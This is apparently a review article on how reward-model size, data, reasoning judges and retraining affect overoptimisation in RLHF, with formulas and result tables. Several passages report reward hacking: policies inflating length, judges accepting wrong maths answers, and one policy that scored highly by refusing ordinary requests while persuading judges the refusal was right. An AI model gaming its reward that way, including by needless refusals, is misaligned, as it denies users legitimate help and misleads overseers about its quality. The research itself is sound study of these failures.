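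For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, so only β varied. The gain has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 nats to 106 and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1. Small changes in β, including errors in estimating it, therefore have large effects. The formula fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

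Random error in the scores can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. A response whose proxy score is x above average then has an expected gold score of

x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

above average. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But the expected gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, so there is no peak.

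Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length when the policy's answers are already far too long. On this account, β measures how badly a proxy handles unfamiliar responses, and its steady decline as proxies grew means that larger ones handled them better. An ordinary held-out test gives little information about β because its responses resemble the training data.

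A larger policy did not seem to need a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. However, they tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that their scaling laws may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

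### Does held-out loss predict robustness?

All those proxies had plenty of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and Gao and colleagues report a loss of 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. The gold score after best-of-1,000 showed a similar threshold. Above that threshold, every size improved with more data, and the larger proxies generally improved faster.

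Since larger models and more data both reduce the loss, Gao and colleagues suggested that two proxies with the same held-out loss might be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them. If so, a developer could use the loss to decide whether to add parameters or collect more comparisons. They compared held-out loss with the gold score after best-of-1,000 sampling and found what they called weak evidence for the idea.

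A reward model with a lower held-out loss doesn't always produce a better policy when training methods differ. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared an ordinary reward model with versions also trained on inputs designed to fool them. The version with the strongest such training had a worse held-out loss than the ordinary model. Policies trained with it still beat those trained with the ordinary model, according to a language model judge, and stayed closer to the starting policy per token. Held-out loss may still be a rough guide for reward models trained in the same way, which is the case Gao and colleagues tested.

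### How data limits the gain

Aouad and colleagues give a precise formula for the limit on gain introduced earlier. As before, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget in nats, and the gold scores are independent and normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ and a random fraction p of responses suits each prompt, the average gain is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

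The proof sets one limit from the KL budget and another from the data.

The KL limit uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's gold score exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. Because the scores are normal, the average of e^f under the starting policy is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then becomes

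t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about other responses, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than choose the best compared response that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt, and the highest of N normal scores is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

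Aouad and colleagues also show that one method can come within a constant factor of the limit. It ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. For a new prompt, it takes a random group of up to e^K suitable responses from that ranking and picks the highest-ranked one.

The data limit grows very slowly. If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since a KL budget much above log(pM) can't raise the limit. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1 for large n, so doubling the comparisons justifies roughly doubling n.

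To test the prediction, the team trained Qwen3 proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the peak gold gain from best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts. They then fitted the peaks with

gain = a + b√(log M).

They repeated this with exponential tilting, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to sampled responses with higher proxy scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the curve explains.

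| Proxy size | Best-of-n | Tilting | Best-of-n, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 | not tested |

The curve fits well at all three sizes, even though the gold scores for the individual prompts examined were not normally distributed. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.990. Curves proportional to √M and M fitted much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

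These fits don't show how much a larger proxy helps, because a and b are fitted separately for each size. Two sizes could have curves of the same shape but very different heights. The team also used the gold model to find the best n, which a developer without one couldn't do.

When data is the limit, a larger reward model can't raise the theoretical maximum gain, but it may bring the actual gain closer to it. Gao and colleagues trained all their proxies on the same 90,000 comparisons, and optimising against the larger ones still produced higher gold scores. In the proof by Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy gives each response its expected gold score based on the comparisons, so a response gets an average score if the comparisons contain no information about it. Optimising against that proxy never lowers the gold score. A real network sometimes gives a bad, unfamiliar response a very high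 score. Extra capacity can help without more data, for example by making the scores of unfamiliar responses more accurate.

The theorem also leaves out pretraining. It assumes that nothing distinguishes one response from another before training on comparisons, but a backbone that already encodes the answer to a factual question can separate right responses from wrong ones. The theorem places no limit on how much a larger backbone's pretrained knowledge can help.

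### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

*Nemotron-Cascade* tested much larger reward models, training Qwen2.5 backbones with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on preference data (the final mixture had 82,000 pairs). RewardBench accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. The paper then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models from this range.

The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model had the highest Arena Hard score under style control. The score of the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model depended heavily on whether the test controlled for style, because that policy had raised its reward largely by writing longer responses. The training curves showed this increase in length, whereas response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

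The policy also did better at mathematics when trained against the largest reward model. Its accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, was about 3 percentage points higher than with the smallest, or roughly one more problem solved. Scores on programming tests differed by less than 1 point. The prompts for this stage of training excluded mathematics and competitive programming, so the larger reward model's advantage didn't come from checking solutions. The team found that training against a reward model made answers less repetitive and verbose, which may have helped the policy reason. A smaller reward model that encourages longer answers would counteract this effect.

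RewardBench scores only roughly predicted these differences. Reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best. The team suggests that the benchmark is largely saturated above 90%, and that a reward model's weaknesses under optimisation matter more.

Size also affected stability. The smaller reward models gave noisier scores, and training with them needed measures such as a KL penalty and a limit on extreme rewards, neither of which the 72-billion-parameter model needed. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data could make training unstable or cause it to collapse. Larger reward models better handled the unfamiliar responses that policies produced.

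However, the comparison may exaggerate the effect of size. The team reports using the same training recipe throughout, and that recipe, as described for the 72-billion-parameter model, has no KL penalty or extra limit on rewards. If the 7-billion-parameter model was used without the measures it needed, better settings might have closed part of the gap.

### Can better policy training make up for a small reward model?

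Ono and colleagues show how much the training method can matter. Training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. Their method calculates how much the reward model's output head would have to change to move a response to the other side of that average. It gives less weight to responses that a small change would move, and can even count the least certain ones in the opposite direction.

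The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person. The policy and the proxy had the same number of parameters in each case.

| Policy and proxy | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the new weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
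| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |

For the smallest pair, the new weighting raised the result by 39 points without changing the reward model. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses stayed around 60% instead of falling towards 50%. The larger pairs gained much less or nothing. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reward model size, because the policy grew along with the proxy and the two largest pairs had a different gold model (GPT-4.1 Nano).

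The method still needed a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty worked like stopping training early, since the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty can therefore prevent a collapse, but in their experiments it didn't raise the best gold score a policy could reach with a given proxy.

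Combining several reward models isn't a reliable substitute either. Ono and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter policy against three proxies at once, lowering the reward when they disagreed. With 410 million parameters per proxy, the gold model rated the policy's summaries higher in only 6.1% of comparisons. With 1 billion parameters per proxy, the figure was 5.9% in a single run.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

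Developers can also stop partway, collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses, and retrain the reward model before continuing. The unfamiliar responses then become part of its training data. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each. The total gain becomes

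R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain from retraining is β · d · log k, which is proportional to β, so the formula predicts a larger benefit for the smaller, less robust reward model. With d = 10, moving from one round to four would reduce the predicted gap between two sizes by about 60%. But the formula assumes that distances add up across rounds, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

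Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After the first round, optimising beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats pushed the average gold score below zero. After four rounds, the methods they compared for combining the data kept the score positive, even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

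The larger proxies did consistently better than the smaller ones. The difference was greatest when the policy trained on either the average or the lowest score from the proxies of all rounds so far. The most reliable method was to train one new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from its original state. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, the average-score and lowest-score methods nearly matched it by the fourth round.

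By contrast, larger members didn't help in the ensembles that Ono and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that those ensembles were trained only on responses from the starting policy, while Wolf and colleagues trained each proxy on responses from a different stage of the policy. If every member lacks the same information, adding parameters to each may not supply it.

The 70- and 160-million-parameter proxies are too small, and too close in size, to show how much retraining would reduce the need for a model with tens of billions of parameters. The results do suggest that the data should be updated as the policy changes. However, pooling four rounds gave the final proxy about four times as many comparisons as the first, so some of the improvement came from having more data.

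### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

Even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can be very slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write. The paper measures how much the scores differ using reward variance, the variance of scores across responses sampled from the policy for the same prompt.

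Suppose a policy chooses between a better and a worse answer with equal probability. Reward model 1 scores them 1 and 0, while reward model 2 scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. But reinforcement learning changes each answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. That distance is 0.5 for reward model 1 and 0.01 for reward model 2, so the policy initially learns 50 times more slowly with reward model 2.

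Multiplying all the scores by 50 would fix this example. Developers often put scores on a common scale, but the problem can remain after that. A reward model might use most of its range to separate good responses from terrible ones that the policy almost never writes, leaving very little difference between the scores of the responses the policy usually writes.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

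(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

with other features of the training held fixed. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The result covers both the proxy score and the gold score. For a simplified policy that can adjust the probability of every response separately, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate one succeeds in their proof because it gives a single good response a much higher score than everything else.

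They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They trained five proxies, varying the share of training prompts for which the comparisons used the policy's own responses. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the proxies and both versions of the gold model.

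| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

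The squeezed gold model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one proxy worked better than training directly on the gold score. After one epoch, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy is partly due to the deliberately squeezed model, and all of these correlations come from only a few reward models.

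Accuracy matters more as training continues. With a proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. Proxies that were accurate on the standard dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own responses tended to cause overoptimisation. Narrowing the gaps between scores doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only their order, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

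Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and which one raised the gold score the most depended on the policy. One 2-billion-parameter reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose fastest, but it was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise with it.

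The best size could therefore also depend on the policy. As a policy improves, its responses may become more similar in quality, and a small reward model that easily separated the early ones might give the later ones almost the same score. A larger reward model might separate finer differences, but the four public models can't be used to test this because their training data also differed. In the controlled experiment, taking the comparisons from the policy's own responses raised the reward variance from 0.314 to 0.630 without adding any parameters.

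## Can reasoning before the verdict replace size?

On benchmarks, a reward model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict can match one several times its size. Evidence is mixed on whether it also trains better policies. In an experiment that compared reward models with and without reasoning at several sizes, those without it usually trained the better policy, and adding parameters helped both kinds.

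### How a generative reward model judges

A generative reward model, often called a judge, keeps its language-modelling head and writes its verdict as text. A direct judge writes only the verdict, such as "A" or "7 out of 10". A reasoning judge writes an analysis first, and may solve the problem itself before checking the responses.

Writing an analysis before the verdict lets a reward model use more computation without adding parameters. A scalar reward model passes the text through its layers once, so its depth limits how many steps it can take in sequence. A reasoning judge runs its layers again for each token it writes, and each pass can use what it has already written. This lets it check a long calculation line by line.

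Repeated votes are another way to spend more computation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, built DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters that works as follows:

1. It reads the prompt and all the responses, in random order.
2. It writes a list of principles that matter for this prompt.
3. It writes a critique of the responses based on those principles.
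4. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
5. It repeats the process several times, and the scores for each response are added up.

Suppose three judgements give response A scores of 7, 8 and 6, and response B scores of 7, 6 and 7. The first judgement is a tie, but A wins by 21 to 20 when the scores are summed. Repeating a scalar model's judgement would not help, because it returns the same number every time.

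Majority voting reduces random errors but reinforces consistent ones. If a judge is right 70% of the time on a given pair, a majority of three independent votes is right 78% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

### What reasoning costs

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b, at three levels of reasoning effort. They measured agreement with the larger judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

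| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

A direct judge with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8, so about 1,000 tokens of reasoning more than made up for the smaller network. The smaller network saves memory but not computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If the prompt and response have 500 tokens, the high-effort judge processes a total of 1,482 tokens, which takes about as much computation as a 24-billion-parameter direct judge. The high-effort judge also takes longer, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

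The extra computation adds up in reinforcement learning, where the judge scores every response the policy samples. The team used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Training took about six times as long with judges that compared responses in pairs as with judges that scored them one at a time, because eight responses form 28 pairs.

### Can a 27-billion-parameter judge match one with 671 billion?

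The DeepSeek team first trained its judge on sampled judgements that agreed with known preferences, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for giving the best response the highest score. The team also trained a scalar reward model to predict which judgements were correct, and in some tests counted only the half that this model rated highest.

The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with larger models. The average covers RewardBench, RMB and two sets of comparisons from PPE, one based on human votes and one on correct answers.

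| Reward model | Judgements | RewardBench | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | 1 | 86.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | 8 | 87.7 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion | 32 | 88.5 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion, with filter | 8 | 89.8 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27 billion, with filter | 32 | 90.4 | 72.8 |
| Same approach, 236 billion | 1 | 85.3 | not given |
| Same approach, 671 billion | 1 | 88.4 | not given |
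| Nemotron-4 scalar model, 340 billion | 1 | 92.0 | 70.5 |

With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter judge matched the 671-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench, and when the filter was added, it beat the larger model with only eight votes. Liu and colleagues conclude that using more computation at judging time can work better than using a larger model.

However, the two larger DeepSeek models had no reinforcement learning and were trained on only 50,000 of the sampled judgements. After the first stage of training alone, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 84.5 with one judgement and 85.3 with eight, which put it level with the 236-billion-parameter model but 3 points behind the largest. Taking 32 votes also required more computation than a single judgement by the largest model. Even if the largest model used all 671 billion parameters on every token, 32 judgements of similar length by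 the smaller one would take more (32 × 27 = 864 billion). The largest model is a mixture of experts, so it uses far fewer than 671 billion.

Voting also adds only 1.1 points when the judge picks the most likely token at each step, as in the first row of the table. A single judgement made that way scores 69.9. The reported gain of 3.1 points is the difference between 32 votes and one randomly sampled judgement, which averages 67.9.

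Voting helped least where the judge could not find the answer itself. On programming questions, DeepSeek-GRM was right 50.1% of the time with one judgement and 49.9% with 32, while a scalar model built on the same backbone reached 68.8%. Giving DeepSeek-GRM the correct answers raised its accuracy to 86.6%.

*RM-R1* found a similar trade-off between size and reasoning. One of its 14-billion-parameter reasoning judges averaged 79.6 on three benchmarks, ahead of scalar models with 70 billion (78.8) and 340 billion parameters (77.1). But on RewardBench alone it scored 88.9, below the 70-billion-parameter model's 95.1. At the smallest size, reasoning was not enough to beat a scalar model of similar size. The best 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.9, while an 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 77.5.

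Much of this evidence compares models with different training data. *RM-R1* made a closer comparison by training the same 32-billion-parameter backbone on the same data with and without reasoning. The reasoning version averaged 81.2 and the direct version 77.4. In *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the judge chooses a few criteria and notes possible problems, then rereads the responses with those in mind. This 8-billion-parameter judge also beat the 70-billion-parameter scalar model on average.

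Better data can help as much as reasoning before the verdict, without the extra computation. The best *RM-R1* judge, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73.0 on RMB, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 86.4.

### Which judgements benefit from reasoning?

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by comparing Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning helped most on maths and coding, where a judge has to check each step. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made judgements worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning can help a judge use the knowledge already in its backbone, but it can't supply facts that are missing from it.

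The larger models had less to gain from reasoning because they were already more accurate without it. *RM-R1* found that the benefit grew with size between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but it measured the benefit of training a judge to reason. Larger models may learn more from such training even if they gain less from switching reasoning on.

More reasoning doesn't always help, either. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof. The model's agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. But for GPT-OSS-120B, more reasoning raised agreement from 72% to 84%. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that a smaller model with more reasoning often judged computer-operating AI agents better than a larger one with less, and at a lower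 cost.

### Direct and reasoning judges in training

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether the more accurate judge also trains the better policy. They chose creative writing, where no program can check the result, and built every model from the Qwen3 family.

The gold judge has 32 billion parameters and answers directly, without reasoning first. It learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story counted as the preferred one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The team then used it to label about 22,000 other pairs and trained proxy judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. The direct judges learned to copy the gold verdicts. The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded verdicts that matched the gold judge's but gave no examples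 of good reasoning.

The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned through online direct preference optimisation (online DPO), which repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes two stories for the same prompt.
2. The proxy judge compares them in both orders, and the pair is dropped if the two verdicts cancel out.
3. Training makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other one by reducing the loss

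−log σ(β · (g(preferred) − g(other))).

Here g is the log of the ratio between a story's probability under the current policy and its probability under a fixed reference policy. The loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, with β · g in place of the reward model's score.

The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A policy with a lead of d points should win a comparison with probability

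1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size. But when the judges were used for training, the direct judges usually produced better policies. The table shows how far the best policy trained with a direct judge was ahead of the best one trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

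| Policy | Judge | Lead with the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
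| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge did better in seven of the eight settings. Its lead averaged 126 points across all eight, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%, and in five settings the interval for the lead was entirely above zero. The intervals reflect only uncertainty in the comparisons between stories, not how much the results could change if the training were repeated.

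Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. Their gold rating fell by an average of 130 points from its peak to the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. In one clear case of overoptimisation, the policy's rating from its reasoning judge kept rising while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

More training made a reasoning judge more accurate but not necessarily better for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 300-step judge was worse. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the judges may have learned reasoning that works on ordinary stories but fails on the unfamiliar ones a policy produces.

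### How large should the judge be relative to the policy?

A judge larger than the policy was still worth having. The table gives gold Elo ratings, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints.

| Policy | Judge | Direct judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |
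| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Reasoning did not replace size for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The best judge overall was the 14-billion-parameter direct judge. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a worse policy than a 4-billion-parameter direct judge, even though it generated far more text. Among reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

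Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and format. Each doubling of judge size adds about 136 Elo points with direct judges and 116 with reasoning judges, while doubling the policy size adds 176 and 119, respectively. These figures are rough averages from so few combinations. Going from a 4- to a 14-billion-parameter direct judge added 163 points, or only about 90 per doubling, so the gains may shrink at larger sizes.

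The best way to divide 12 billion parameters between the policy and the judge depended on whether the judge reasoned before its verdict. With a direct judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 132 points higher than the reverse. With a reasoning judge, the smaller policy and larger judge scored 86 points higher. These splits require different amounts of compute, because a reasoning judge writes much more and the judge is needed only during training. A developer who wants a model that takes little compute to run might prefer the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter direct judge, which came within 15 points of the 8-billion-parameter policy.

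*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026), like *Nemotron-Cascade*, supports using a judge much larger than the policy. It trained a 7-billion-parameter policy that reasons about images, using Qwen2.5 judges of four sizes. The policy's score on V*, a test of finding details in images, rose from 69.1 before training to 80.1 with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 85.9 with 14 billion, 88.0 with 32 billion and 90.1 with 72 billion.

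The judge's own ability may matter more than its size relative to the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies on primary-school maths problems with direct judges that answered only yes or no. The table shows the share of wrong answers the judges accepted late in training.

| Judge | 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
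| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% | 54% |

A 3-billion-parameter judge paired with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy took about 26 steps to reach the same level of error that a 7-billion-parameter judge paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached after about 90. If the size ratio were decisive, the smaller judge should have taken longer, because it was larger relative to its policy. But Wang tested only 12 combinations, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Size was not a reliable guide across model families either. With the smaller policy, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

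### How reliable is the gold judge?

The advantage of direct judges in the creative-writing experiment depends on ratings from a gold judge that is itself a direct judge from the same model family, so it may share preferences with them that people don't have. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a direct judge had the same opening line.

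Raychev and colleagues had a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from two of the settings. It preferred the policy trained with the direct judge in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%), so the test doesn't establish which format is better. But the gold ratings for those policies predict about 60 wins, so the result suggests that the gold judge exaggerated the difference.

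The experiment also can't show that reasoning itself caused the problem, because the two kinds of judge had different training. Creative writing may be unusually ill-suited to step-by-step analysis, and the team did not train judges for maths, code or safety.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges trained better policies than non-reasoning judges did, at least according to their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which also reasons before scoring. They trained Qwen3 judges to imitate the gold judge, then used those Qwen3 judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests.

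Every policy trained with a direct judge eventually showed severe overoptimisation. Larger direct judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed it and raised the peak gold score but did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising. More reasoning effort produced better policies on average. *RRC* also found that policies improved when generative reward models used more computation.

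However, one policy had learned to get high gold scores by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that persuaded judges the refusal was correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The reasoning judges had the same weakness as the gold judge, so the gold score could not show it.

How the judges learned to reason may explain much of the conflict between the results of Liu and colleagues and those of Raychev and colleagues. Liu and colleagues' successful judges first learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning. When the team skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues had, the reasoning judges led to the same overoptimisation as direct ones. At 4 billion parameters, judges trained in these two ways agreed with the gold judge almost equally often on fixed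 responses (85.9 and 85.1), but the policies trained against them were very different.

In both studies, the more successful proxies also used the same format as the gold judge, so resembling the judge may have mattered more than whether they reasoned or answered directly. Testing this would require training the same proxies against gold judges of both formats and having people rate the resulting policies.
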